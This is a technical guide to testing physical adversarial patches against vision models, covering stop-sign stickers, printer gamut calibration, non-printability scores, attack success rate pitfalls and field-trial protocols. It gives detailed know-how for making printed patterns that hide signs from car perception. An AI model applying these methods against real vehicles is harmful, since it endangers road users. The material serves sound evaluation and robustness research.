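# Testing Physical Adversarial Attacks: Fabrication, Field Trials, Simulation and Mixed Reality

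## Physical adversarial attacks and the ways of testing them

A physical adversarial attack is an object designed to make a machine-vision system misread or miss what is in front of its camera. The best-studied case is a stop sign with printed stickers, which a human driver still recognizes but a neural network may classify as a speed limit sign or fail to detect. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on paper, photographed them with a phone and found that the photographs could still fool an image classifier. Within two years other groups had fooled classifiers with eyeglass frames, road signs and 3D-printed objects.

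### Models, patches and kinds of error

*Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes traffic sign recognition as two tasks, detection and classification. An image classifier takes a picture of one object and assigns it a label from a fixed list. An object detector takes the whole camera frame and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for each object it finds. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, do this in a single pass. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions of the frame and then label them.

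A result against a classifier is weak evidence about a detector, because a detector must also find the sign in the frame. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers, using photographs they had cropped by hand to show only the sign. One set of black and white stickers made a classifier read a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every stationary photograph. When they cropped the photographs semi-randomly instead, the average success rate fell to 70%.

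An adversarial patch is a printed or displayed pattern, confined to part of a scene, that an optimisation program has tuned to make a vision model err. On a stop sign, it may be a few stickers or a poster over the whole face. Purely digital attacks can make tiny changes to every pixel of an image, but a sticker cannot change the sky behind the sign, and a camera may not register tiny changes. Physical patches are therefore usually visible and bold.

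An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular label, such as the speed limit above. For object detectors, *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) distinguishes hiding attacks from appearing attacks. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, as when stickers cause a car to miss a stop sign. An appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there, as when a car takes a poster on a wall for a stop sign.

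The victim model is the vision model whose errors the test measures. An attacker with full ("white-box") access to it can calculate how each change to the patch affects the output. Car makers do not publish their models, so an attacker on the road has only "black-box" access and has to make the patch on a surrogate, a model that is open to inspection, and then try it on the victim. A patch that also fools the victim is said to transfer, but transfer is unreliable. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four models of production car, and 2 of 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign type succeeded.

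### From digital file to vehicle action

The pattern has to pass through a chain of steps before it can affect a car. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, group the physical ones into manufacturing, which turns a file into an object, and re-sampling, in which a camera turns the object back into data. They write the image that reaches the model as

$$x_{adv} = x + R(M(\delta),\, c)$$

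where $x$ is the clean image, $\delta$ the digital pattern, $M$ the manufacturing, $R$ the re-sampling and $c$ the conditions at the moment of capture. A digital attack is simply $x + \delta$. A physical test exists to find out what $M$, $R$ and $c$ do to the pattern.

**File and print.** The file is a grid of colour values. It may contain colours that no printer can reproduce and detail too fine for a passing camera to resolve. Printing shifts the colours and blurs some of the detail, by an amount that depends on the printer and the material.

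Mounting sets the patch's size, position and tilt. Eykholt and colleagues found that the position of the stickers on the sign affected the attack, so careless placement can weaken a good pattern. A pattern large enough to cover a full-size sign may need several sheets of paper, which leaves seams.

Sun, shade and headlamps change the brightness and colour of a printed adversarial pattern, and glare on a glossy surface can wash it out. Wang and colleagues tested production cars on sunny afternoons and kept the light between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, which makes their runs comparable with each other but leaves dusk, rain and night untested.

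**Lens.** The lens determines how large the sign is in the image. For a flat object that faces the camera,

$$\text{size in pixels} = \frac{\text{focal length in pixels} \times \text{object size}}{\text{distance}}$$

The focal length in pixels is the lens's focal length divided by the width of one sensor pixel. A 4 mm lens over pixels 0.004 mm wide therefore has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. With that camera, a stop sign 0.75 m across is 1,000 × 0.75 / 10 = 75 pixels wide at 10 m, and 15 pixels wide at 50 m. A 20 cm sticker on the sign is 20 pixels wide at 10 m and only 4 at 50 m. Turning the sign 60 degrees away from the camera roughly halves its width in the image.

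Fine detail is the first part of a pattern to be lost when a camera photographs it from a distance. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) study decals on vehicle roofs as a drone would photograph them, and calculate how many cells of the pattern fall across one image pixel. They multiply the number of cells across the patch by the ground distance that one pixel covers, then divide by the width of the patch. The same calculation for a pattern of 256 cells across the whole 0.75 m stop sign gives about 3.4 cells per pixel at 10 m and 17 at 50 m. The sensor averages the cells in each pixel into one colour, regardless of the colours the optimiser assigned to them.

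**Camera processing.** A camera's image signal processor turns raw sensor readings into a picture through steps such as colour reconstruction, noise reduction and sharpening. *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines* (2021) describes attacks that exploit slight differences in these steps to target individual camera types. A patch may therefore fail in phone footage but work on a car's camera, or the reverse.

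**Model output.** Many systems shrink the frame before the model processes it. Reducing a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide shrinks the 15-pixel sign to 5 pixels. How the model was trained also matters. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, printed a stop-sign pattern supplied by its designers and tested footage of it on their own copy of Faster R-CNN. The detector missed the sign only about 5% of the time, averaged over distances from 4 to 45 m. They suspect that their copy differed from the designers', even though both have the same architecture.

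**Vehicle action.** A car acts on perception outputs from a series of frames. Tracking software can follow an object through frames in which it goes undetected, and some production cars store a detected sign until they have passed it, so an error in one frame does not necessarily change what the car does.

### Expectation over transformation

An attacker cannot choose the distance, angle and light at which a car will meet the sign. The standard answer is expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. EOT searches for the pattern with the lowest expected attack loss over many random changes to the image:

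$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\,L\big(f(t(x,\delta))\big)\,\big]$$

Here $t$ is one transformation, such as a particular scale, rotation and brightness; $T$ is the distribution from which the program draws it; $t(x,\delta)$ is the image of the sign with the patch under that transformation; $f$ is the model; and $L$ is a loss that is low when the attack works. For a hiding attack on a stop sign, $L$ could be the detector's confidence that a stop sign is present. At each step the program draws a batch of transformations, calculates the average loss and adjusts the patch's colours to lower it. The original version uses the same idea but maximises the probability of a target label, with a penalty for visible colour change.

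The result depends heavily on $T$, the range of transformations used to optimize the attack. For their 3D-printed objects, Athalye and colleagues allowed any rotation and multiplied overall brightness by 0.5 to 2 and each colour channel by 0.7 to 1.3. Eykholt and colleagues objected that synthetic changes may miss real physical effects, so they added photographs of real signs taken at different distances and angles.

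Earlier stop-sign attacks sampled the sign's size in pixels uniformly, which does not match what a camera records from a moving car. Wang and colleagues' stop-sign study combined the projection formula with a constant driving speed and showed that the number of frames at a given pixel size falls with the square of that size. For example, a car travelling at 25 mph with a 20-frame-per-second camera and the 1,000-pixel focal length used above records about 72 frames between 50 m and 10 m from the sign. The sign is under 30 pixels wide in about 45 of them. A patch tuned on a uniform spread of sizes is therefore trained on too few of the small signs that appear in most frames.

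EOT is a method for making patches, not for testing them. A high success rate over transformations from $T$ shows that the optimiser found a pattern that works for $T$, which is the designer's guess about real conditions. Athalye and colleagues state that the method gives no guarantees for views outside the chosen distribution, and they tested their printed objects separately, with 100 photographs of each. A turtle designed to pass for a rifle was classified as one in 82 photographs, and a baseball designed to pass for an espresso was classified as one in 59. Rendered objects in the same paper averaged 83.4%, which is close to the turtle's result but well above the baseball's.

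In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction between generating a patch and evaluating it. They compared real photographs with a method that warps a flat picture of the patch and pastes it into the scene. In close views from a steep angle, that method could predict a high success rate where the real patch almost never worked.

### Attack success rate

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Eykholt and colleagues compute it over pairs of photographs, one of the clean sign and one of the sign with the patch, from the same distance and angle:

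$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{pairs where the victim is right on the clean sign and fails on the patched sign}}{\text{pairs where the victim is right on the clean sign}}$$

A model fails under an untargeted attack if it gives any wrong answer, under a targeted attack if it gives the attacker's chosen wrong label, and under a hiding attack if it doesn't detect the object. In one experiment, researchers put graffiti-like stickers on a stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 m away. The classifier read the clean sign correctly from all 15. It classified the stickered sign as "Speed Limit 45" from 10 positions, "Yield" from one and "Stop" from four. The targeted attack success rate (ASR) is 10/15, or 67%, and the untargeted ASR is 11/15, or 73%. With only 15 photographs, both rates have a wide margin of error.

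Requiring that the detector find the clean sign can change a result completely. Wang, Luo and colleagues report an overall ASR of 71.2% for one attack on YOLOv2, an older detector, averaged over nine distance ranges. In the five ranges beyond 20 m, YOLOv2 never detected the clean sign either, yet each range counts as about 100% success. Between 10 and 20 m, it detected the patched sign slightly more often than the clean one. It always detected the clean sign only below 10 m, where the patch hid the sign in 41.8% of frames at 4 to 5 m and 10.0% at 5 to 10 m. The 71.2% is therefore close to meaningless as a measure of the patch, but the paper's conclusions about vehicle behaviour do not depend on it, since the team also ran the clean sign through the driving software.

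Even a correctly computed attack success rate (ASR) includes failures that any sticker would cause by covering part of the sign. Researchers can measure how many with a size-matched control, which is an object of the same size in the same position but without the optimised pattern. In their drone study, Shrestha and colleagues found that most of the raw success against detectors came from the presence of an applied object, whatever its pattern. After they subtracted the control's rate, no detector showed an effect above 2.6 percentage points.

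### Which parts of the chain are real

In a physical trial, the patch, the location and the camera are real, but the car often only carries the camera. Eykholt and colleagues fixed a phone to a car, started filming about 76 m from the sign, drove past at up to 20 mph and later ran the classifier on every tenth frame. A test of a complete vehicle uses the car's own camera and software, and the tester can usually observe only the dashboard display and the car's behaviour.

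Other test settings compute part of the chain instead of running it physically. Digital insertion renders the patch into an existing photograph. A simulator such as CARLA, an open-source program for driving research, generates the whole scene. It also allows closed-loop tests, in which the system's output steers the vehicle and so changes the next camera image. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) distinguishes a perception gap, where simulated sensors differ from real ones, from an actuation gap, where the simulated vehicle moves differently from a real one. Researchers can measure the perception gap directly. For *SoK* (2022), a review of AI security in driving, a team drove towards a printed adversarial stop sign 20 times, repeated the approach once in a simulator, and correlated the detector's confidence along the real approaches with its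 confidence along the simulated one.

Yuan and Zhang build a 3D model of a real place from many photographs, attach a fixed patch and render the scene from new viewpoints. They use these renders to find the patch's operational envelope, the range of distances, angles and other conditions in which it succeeds.

Mixed-reality testing, in the description of *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), replaces parts of the simulated loop with physical components. Which parts varies a good deal:

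- In *E2E-Fly* (2026), a real quadrotor flies in a motion-capture room while its software receives rendered images that match its position.
- *A Mixed-Reality Testbed for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines simulated traffic scenarios with physical robots.
- Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MetAdv*, connect a CARLA-based platform for adversarial attacks to laboratory robots and commercial cars.
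- Other systems draw virtual objects into the live images of a real camera.

The label "mixed reality" therefore tells a reader little until the tester has listed what was physical.

| Setting | Patch | Place and light | Lens and camera processing | Vision model | Vehicle action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical trial | Real | Real | Real, often a phone or other substitute camera | Real, often run later on recordings | Usually not tested |
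| Complete vehicle | Real | Real | Real | Real, the manufacturer's own | Real |
| Digital insertion | Computed | Real in the photograph, computed on the patch | Real for the photograph, imitated for the patch | Real | Not tested |
| Simulator | Computed | Computed | Computed | Real, or replaced by measured detection rates | Computed |
| 3D reconstruction | Computed | Rebuilt from photographs of a real place | Computed | Real | Usually not tested |
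| Mixed reality | Real or computed | Real, computed or blended | Real images with virtual objects added, or fully computed images | Real | Usually real, sometimes with a small robot in place of a car |

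## Making the test object: printing, materials and size

The object in a physical test has to match its digital pattern closely. Otherwise, an attack may fail only because of a bad print. The tester has to choose the size, printer and material before generating the pattern, because each limits the patterns the optimiser can use.

### Size and mounting surface

The mounting surface sets the maximum size. Shrestha and colleagues require a decal to fit on one flat panel without overhang. In a composite image, a patch can stretch across a truck's cab, the gap behind it and the cargo bed, but nobody could stick such a patch to a real truck. A patch on a traffic sign can be no larger than the sign's face. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents patches that follow the sign's edge, so the tester has to cut out a narrow shape and align it with the border.

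Some objects are too large for an ordinary printer. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, printed an A0-sized patch (about 1,189 × 841 mm) for a car roof and strips of about 3,200 × 200 mm to lay around the car. The digital roof patch was 200 × 160 pixels, a ratio of 1.25 to 1, while A0 has a ratio of 1.41 to 1. Printing such a file to fill the sheet stretches it by about 13% in one direction, so it is best to set the print's proportions before optimising the patch.

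A full-size stop sign, 0.75 m across, fits on one A0 sheet. On A4 paper it takes 12 sheets, in three columns and four rows, and the seams run across the pattern. A 20 cm sticker fits on a single A4 sheet.

Patterns can also be tested on a small replica. An object's size in the image depends on the ratio of its real size to its distance from the camera, so a stop sign 21 cm across, the width of an A4 sheet, looks as large at 2.8 m as a full-size sign does at 10 m. Shrestha and colleagues relied on this when they put printed decals on die-cast model vehicles. They point out that scaling preserves the size in the image but not the material's response to light, the surface finish, the effect of the air in between or the camera's motion. Replicas are useful for screening patterns cheaply, but they are weak evidence of how those patterns would perform on full-size signs.

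### Measuring the printer

A printer's gamut is the set of colours it can reproduce with a given ink and material. When a file contains a colour outside the gamut, colour-management software replaces it with one at the gamut's edge. An optimiser that works in screen colours does not account for this substitution.

To measure their printer's colour error, Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, evenly spaced through the screen's range, on the material they planned to use. They scanned the print, corrected its geometry using four square markers in the corners, and compared each printed colour with the one they had requested. The median error was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, and one colour in twenty was off by more than about 24.9.

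CIEDE2000 is a measure of colour difference designed to match human vision. Identical colours score 0, the smallest difference people notice between colours placed side by side is about 1, and black and white are 100 apart. An error of 14.4 is easy to see at a glance. A neural network may be more or less sensitive than a person to the same shift.

The printed colours were also duller. Chroma measures how far a colour is from grey:

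$$C^{*} = \sqrt{(a^{*})^2 + (b^{*})^2}$$

where $a^{*}$ and $b^{*}$ are a colour's positions on a green–red and a blue–yellow axis. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 in the file to 32.7 on the print, a loss of 46%.

A camera can replace the scanner. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, attacked face recognition with printed eyeglass frames. They printed a palette that covered a fifth of the RGB colour range, photographed it and obtained at least 10,000 distinct printable colours, which they reduced to a representative 30. They also built a map from requested colours to printed ones, and used it to set each pixel in the final image file to the colour that would print closest to the one they wanted.

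*TRAP* (2026), an attack on models that control robots, trains a small neural network on a digital colour board and a photograph of the printed board. It applies this network during optimisation so that the optimiser works with approximately the colours the camera will record.

A scan isolates the print, while a photograph also captures the effects of the lighting and the camera's processing. The photograph is therefore closer to what the victim model receives, but its measurements are valid only for that camera in that light.

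### The non-printability score

Sharif and colleagues also introduced the non-printability score (NPS), a penalty that steers the optimiser towards printable colours. For one pixel of the pattern with colour $\hat{p}$, and a list $P$ of printable colours, it is

$$\text{NPS}(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

The pattern's score is the sum of its pixels' scores, and the optimiser minimises it together with the attack loss. Each pixel's score is the product of its distances from the listed colours, so it is zero if the pixel matches any of them. However, the product of many small distances is tiny even without a match. With channels running from 0 to 1, a pixel at a distance of 0.5 from each of 30 listed colours would score about one billionth.

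*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), which hides people from a detector, uses the distance to the nearest printable colour instead:

$$L_{nps} = \sum_{\hat{p}} \min_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|$$

The survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) gives a version of the formula that squares this distance, so NPS values are comparable only if they were computed with the same formula and colour list.

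The main weakness is the list of colours. According to Shrestha and colleagues, researchers usually compute the score against a generic set instead of measuring their own printer's colours. They describe the original score in the same way, which is not quite fair, since Sharif and colleagues printed and photographed their own palette. The problem lies in later reuse. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* describes its score as a measure of how well "a common printer" can represent the colours, and *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) still uses the score. A low score against another printer's colours is little evidence that the tester's own printer can reproduce the design.

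NPS is also only a penalty, so the optimiser can keep an unprintable colour if it helps the attack enough. How often this happens depends on the penalty's weight, which Sharif and colleagues set to 0.25 and Woo and Lee set to 0.01, though their loss functions also differed in other ways. Shrestha and colleagues instead imposed a hard limit by replacing each colour in the pattern with the nearest colour from a chosen set. The median distance from the patch's colours to the nearest colour their printer could produce was 8.0 on the CIEDE2000 scale with a generic set and zero with the measured set.

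Most of these methods add a second penalty, total variation, which is the sum of the colour differences between neighbouring pixels. Sharif and colleagues included it because a camera is unlikely to capture extreme differences between neighbouring pixels accurately.

### How much detail is worth printing

Total variation discourages fine detail in general. The cells-per-pixel calculation from the previous section shows how much of it can reach the sensor. If a patch $s$ metres wide has $R$ cells across it and one image pixel covers $g$ metres, the number of cells per pixel is

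$$\rho = \frac{g}{s/R} = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Shrestha and colleagues used 256 cells across 2.0 m, and one pixel of the drone camera covered 0.056 m, so $\rho = 256 \times 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.2$. The patch was only 36 pixels wide in the image. They blurred the patch by a matching amount during optimisation so that detail the camera could not resolve would not lower the loss.

Setting $\rho$ to 1 in the formula also gives the largest useful number of cells, $R = s/g$. For the camera in the previous section, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel covers 1 cm of a sign at 10 m and 5 cm at 50 m, so a 0.75 m stop sign has room for 75 useful cells across at 10 m and 15 at 50 m. A 1 cm cell is more than 100 times as wide as the dot spacing of a 300-dot-per-inch printer, so a sharper printer would not help at these distances.

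These limits can remove most of an attack's strength. Shrestha and colleagues compared an unconstrained 1.2 m patch with one that had to respect the band limit, stay smooth, use a fixed palette and stay close to an ordinary cargo marking. In rendered images, the ASR against one model fell from 4.2% to 0.1%. The number of values the optimiser could adjust fell from 196,608 to 378. The comparison applies all four limits at once, so it does not isolate the effect of printable colours.

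### What a measured ink set changes

To isolate the effect of the colours, Shrestha and colleagues optimised two patches with 17 identical settings, including size, surrogate models, training images and number of steps. The patches differed only in their ink set, with one using the evenly spaced colours and the other the measured gamut. The researchers repeated each run with three random seeds, because changing the seed alone changes the patch. They inserted the patches into rendered drone images and tested 11 models. Seven were segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes. One of the seven, CLIPSeg, segments whatever a text prompt describes.

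| Victim | Task | Mean ASR, even colour set | Mean ASR, measured gamut | Difference (points) | Three-seed ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 65.5% | 77.5% | +12.0 | Separate |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 10.6% | 14.7% | +4.1 | Separate |
| FCN-R50 | Segmentation | 18.7% | 21.3% | +2.5 | Overlap |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | Segmentation | 5.0% | 6.0% | +1.0 | Overlap |
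| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.2% | 1.7% | +0.5 | Separate |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | Segmentation | 3.7% | 3.5% | −0.3 | Overlap |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | Segmentation by prompt | 55.3% | 43.4% | −12.0 | Separate |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | Segmentation by prompt | 53.6% | 41.4% | −12.2 | Separate |
| RetinaNet | Detection | 5.4% | 5.1% | −0.2 | Overlap |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.7 | Barely separate |
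| FCOS | Detection | 6.6% | 5.6% | −1.0 | Separate |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 6.2% | 4.4% | −1.8 | Separate |

The differences come from unrounded figures. They are the same with or without the size-matched control, because both patches share one control.

Restricting the patch to printable colours made it stronger against some victims and weaker against others, so a tester cannot assume that a generic colour set either overstates or understates an attack. The largest gain, on DeepLabv3, needs some caution because that model found only 27% of the vehicles even without a patch. With only three seeds, an exact test also cannot return a p-value below 0.10, even when the two ranges do not overlap.

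The gains might have come from the printable palette's fewer and duller colours, which would keep the optimiser from adding detail that the camera loses anyway. Shrestha and colleagues tested this on SegFormer-B0 with eleven more patches. One of them, from a new run of the measured palette, scored 15.1%.

- With eight colours throughout, palettes of higher chroma scored 14.6% and 14.2%, about the same as the measured one. Only a palette with half the chroma did clearly worse, at 10.3%.
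- With chroma held roughly constant, palettes of 3, 5, 16 and 32 colours scored 11.0%, 11.9%, 10.7% and 12.6%. There is no trend with the number of colours.
- Three palettes kept the number and lightness of the measured colours, and roughly their chroma, but had random hues. They scored 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%.

The random hues produced the widest spread, about three times the variation between seeds. The explanation fails, and the particular colours a printer can produce seem to matter, though nobody has yet shown why. Each palette had only one run against one model, so differences below about 4 points could be chance.

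If the result holds, switching printers or paper can change the attack even when the two gamuts look equally large, which is a good reason to remeasure the gamut after each switch and publish it.

### Paper, film, cloth and solid objects

Researchers have used very different materials. Sharif and colleagues printed on glossy photo paper with a home inkjet printer. Hamon and Junklewitz (2023), in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, put 80 g office paper on a real European stop sign. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, made stickers on heavy 300 g paper. The three teams also used different patterns, cameras and target models, so their results do not show which material works best.

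Gloss is mainly a problem outdoors. Sharif and colleagues took their photographs in a room without exterior windows, where a glossy print causes little trouble. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) filmed a Jeep in the California desert for *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. Bright sun caused glare on reflective surfaces, and the car threw up clouds of dust that altered the recorded colours of the patch. A matt finish reduces glare. Thin paper wrinkles, lets some of the sign show through and is ruined by rain, so adhesive vinyl is more practical outdoors. Sunlight fades ink and dirt changes the patch's colours, so if a test lasts several days, the tester should scan or photograph the patch again at the end.

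Real traffic signs have retroreflective sheeting, which returns headlamp light towards the car, while paper and ordinary vinyl scatter that light in all directions. At night, a paper sticker on a real sign therefore looks much darker than the surface around it, whatever its colours by day. A paper copy of the whole sign is also a poor substitute for a real one at night, so daytime results do not carry over to night-time driving. Testers who print on reflective film instead have to measure the gamut again on that film.

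Curved and flexible surfaces distort the pattern. *DOEPatch* (2023) enlarged a patch of 300 × 300 pixels to 30 × 30 cm, or 1 mm per pixel, and printed it on a white cotton T-shirt, where any fold hides or bends part of it. Some attacks include such bending in the optimisation, such as AdvHat, a hat sticker that targets face recognition.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball in colour. Solid objects like these will not lie flat on a scanner, so the tester has to check their colours from photographs. Sharif and colleagues avoided this problem by printing the front of their eyeglass frames on paper, cutting it out and attaching it to a real pair of glasses.

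### Checking and mounting the print

Printing can change pixel values by much more than an attack does. Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned a pattern and found an average error of 22.9 per pixel. Their digital attack on a whole face had changed each pixel by only 1.7 on average, so printing errors would have obscured it.

A patch can lose most of its effect when printed, even on an expensive printer. Biton and colleagues used an industrial printer that costs about $35,000. They made patches against two detectors for five objects, including a car and a stop sign, and photographed the objects from 0.5 m. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with the patch inserted digitally and 0.90 with the printed sticker. YOLOv3's confidence for the stop sign fell from 1.00 to 0.82 with the digital patch, but only to 0.99 with the printed one.

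They attribute the loss partly to colour and report that 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. That figure exaggerates the difference because it counts every changed pixel, however small the change. Even photographs of one unchanged scene, taken 30 seconds apart, differed in 78% of pixels. The overall size of the difference is better evidence, averaging about 14,200 between file and print, compared with 8,300 between repeated photographs.

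*Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) seems to contradict this, but its simulation is a poor guide to how an ordinary patch will survive printing. It simulates printing errors as random colour changes of up to 20%, which reduced an ordinary patch's success rate from 89.4% to 83.3% and that of a patch restricted to dark colours from 74.2% to 27.3%. These changes are random from pixel to pixel, so a camera that averages many pixels will cancel most of them. Real printers shift whole regions of colour in the same direction, as the chart above shows.

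A check should cover more than hue. *DOEPatch* compares the distribution of hues before and after printing, which would miss a general loss of saturation. In *Breaking the Illusion* (2024), a patch printed on standard paper looked less saturated in photographs than in its file. The simplest full check is to print a strip of known colours beside the patch, scan both and calculate the same colour error as for the chart.

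The next step is to measure the object with a ruler. Shrestha and colleagues found that their software had reported a decal size taken from a settings file instead of from the patch itself. They also reassembled a printed frame of position markers incorrectly, so its width was 0.55 times its height when the two should have been equal, and they could no longer use it to work out where the camera had been. Photographing the mounted object from straight ahead, with a ruler in view, reveals both kinds of mistake before the session starts.

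### What published descriptions leave out

Hamon and Junklewitz, of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tried to rebuild GRAPHITE, a published attack, from its paper and code. They chose it because they considered it the most advanced method with adequate documentation. In its white-box form, GRAPHITE starts with a patch over the whole sign and optimises it over 100 random transformations. If the patch succeeds in at least 80% of them, the program cuts away the regions that contribute least and optimises again. It repeats this until an attempt fails, and keeps the last patch that worked.

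The paper did not describe every step precisely. Some settings, such as the step size and the number of iterations, appeared only as default values in the code, which had faults that Hamon and Junklewitz had to fix. After the fixes, their version's patches succeeded in 75.37% of transformations, against 77.53% for the original implementation. When they used a different set of transformations, the average success rate dropped to 54.97%, which suggests that the attack partly overfits to its default set. Results also varied widely with the choice of sign and target label.

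Further digital tests supported the same conclusion. A change of perspective alone reduced success from 70% to 23%. Combining it with a 5-degree rotation of the patch and changes in hue, brightness and saturation reduced success to between 7% and 18%.

They then printed patches on A4 paper with an office printer and placed them on the stop sign as accurately as they could. In the laboratory, the attack held up fairly well when the light changed, but slightly changing the camera's angle and direction could make it succeed or fail. Despite their expertise in AI and security, they could not set up a stable process for making robust patches in the time they had. They blame imperfect printing, camera noise and manual handling, and note that published protocols tend to overlook how patches are printed and placed.

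This was a qualitative trial of one attack, so it does not prove that GRAPHITE fails on real signs. It does show that a success rate and a code link are not enough for another team to repeat a physical result. A usable description also gives:

- the printer, ink, material and finish;
- the printed size, and the number of sheets if there was more than one;
- the measured colours of a chart or strip from the same printer and material;
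- the final print file, including any colour correction;
- the position of the patch on the object, with a photograph;
- every setting and transformation that the optimiser used.

### The cost of another variant

Printing can be very cheap. Sharif and colleagues paid about $0.22 for each pair of eyeglass frames, so printing four patterns for each of three people cost less than $3. But each person also sat for five sessions of 30 to 50 photographs, one without the frames and one for each pattern, for a total of 15 sessions. When one person's frames failed completely against one of the models, the team designed larger ones, which required another print and more photographs.

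Outdoor tests cost far more per session. Hartnett and colleagues needed access to a desert property, a vehicle and a hired drone photographer to record 22 videos. With such requirements, a team cannot easily adjust a pattern and retest it the next day.

Any change to the pattern, size or material means a new print, so the number of objects grows quickly. Shrestha and colleagues optimised at least 17 patches for their ink-set experiments and printed one. Repeating the ink-set comparison physically, with two ink sets and three seeds, would require six patches, a size-matched control and the clean sign, making eight objects to photograph at every distance and angle. A second material would add seven more. If the new prints arrived on another day, the tester would also have to photograph the clean sign and the old patches again, because the light would have changed.

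A new victim model, however, can be tested on existing images. Hartnett and colleagues ran four versions of their detector on every image that contained a printed patch, without extra field work. The original photographs and video are therefore worth keeping for testing later models.

In *Towards the Realistic Evaluation of Evasion Attacks using CARLA*, Cornelius, Martin and colleagues (2019) describe a "non-trivial amount of iteration" between designing, making and testing their adversarial stop signs and T-shirts, so they moved part of the work into a driving simulator. Biton and colleagues dealt with the same problem by replacing the print with a projector, which can show a new pattern at every optimisation step.

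## Running a physical trial: distance, angle, light and camera

With the print mounted, the tester has to photograph it from enough positions to find out where it works. A basic trial has five steps:

1. Choose a grid of distances and angles, and mark each position on the ground.
2. Fix the light, or measure it at the surface of the object.
3. Put the camera on the first mark and photograph the clean object, the patched object and the size-matched control without moving the camera.
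4. Do the same at every other mark.
5. Film the same objects from a moving camera.

Photographs from fixed positions show the distances and angles at which the patch works. Video recorded as the camera approaches shows how much of the approach falls within that range, and includes the effects of vibration, blur and changing light.

### Distances and angles

On a straight road, distance and angle change together. If a sign stands 3 m to the side of the camera's path, the viewing angle is about 6 degrees from 30 m down the road, 17 degrees from 10 m and 31 degrees from 5 m. A grid that combines every distance with every angle therefore includes many photographs from positions that a car is rarely in, such as 45 degrees from 30 m.

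Eykholt and colleagues chose 15 positions that roughly follow this pattern. They photographed their stop signs at five angles from 1.5 m, up to 60 degrees, three angles from 3 m, and two each from 4.6 and 6.1 m. From 7.6, 9.1 and 12.2 m they took only head-on views. They kept the camera at about the same height throughout.

A coarse grid of test positions can miss failures. One set of stickers in the same study, meant to turn "Stop" into "Speed Limit 80", worked from 12 of the 15 positions. From 3 m it worked head-on and at 30 degrees but failed at 15 degrees, so a trial at only 0 and 30 degrees would have missed the failure.

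The grid should also include distances at which the sign appears small in the image. With the 1,000-pixel lens used earlier, a 0.75 m stop sign is still about 60 pixels wide at 12 m, but it is under 30 pixels wide beyond 25 m, where most frames of an approach from 50 m are taken. It makes sense to extend the grid only as far as the victim model still recognises the clean sign.

### Light and matched photographs

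A light meter held against the sign gives the illuminance in lux, which is much more useful than a label such as "bright" or "dim" because another team can reproduce it. Eykholt and colleagues did not control the light, which ranged from indoor lighting to daylight. Outdoors, the simplest precaution is to photograph the clean sign before and after the patched one. If the two clean photographs differ noticeably, the light has changed too much for a fair comparison.

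Cameras adjust their exposure and white balance automatically, and a bright patch can change both for the whole picture. Locking these settings isolates the effect of the pattern. A car's camera adjusts itself too, so at least one set of photographs should use the automatic settings.

The clean object should be a print on the same material as the patched one. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attached printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards them. Their detector found the real sign from further away than any of the prints, including the clean one. They attributed this to the prints being smaller, blurrier and less reflective. Comparing a patched print with the real metal sign would therefore have overstated the patch's effect.

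They also recommend taking several photographs in each setting, because a detector's ordinary mistakes vary from shot to shot while the effect of a patch is fairly consistent. A trial with five distances, three angles, two light levels, three objects and five shots of each combination produces 450 photographs, but repeated shots from one position are not independent evidence.

### From still photographs to a moving car

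Eykholt and colleagues found no standard way to test physical attacks, so they proposed a two-stage protocol. The first stage is the set of stationary photographs described above. The second is a drive-by test, in which they filmed a clean sign and a patched one from a car on a straight track and applied the same success formula to the sampled frames.

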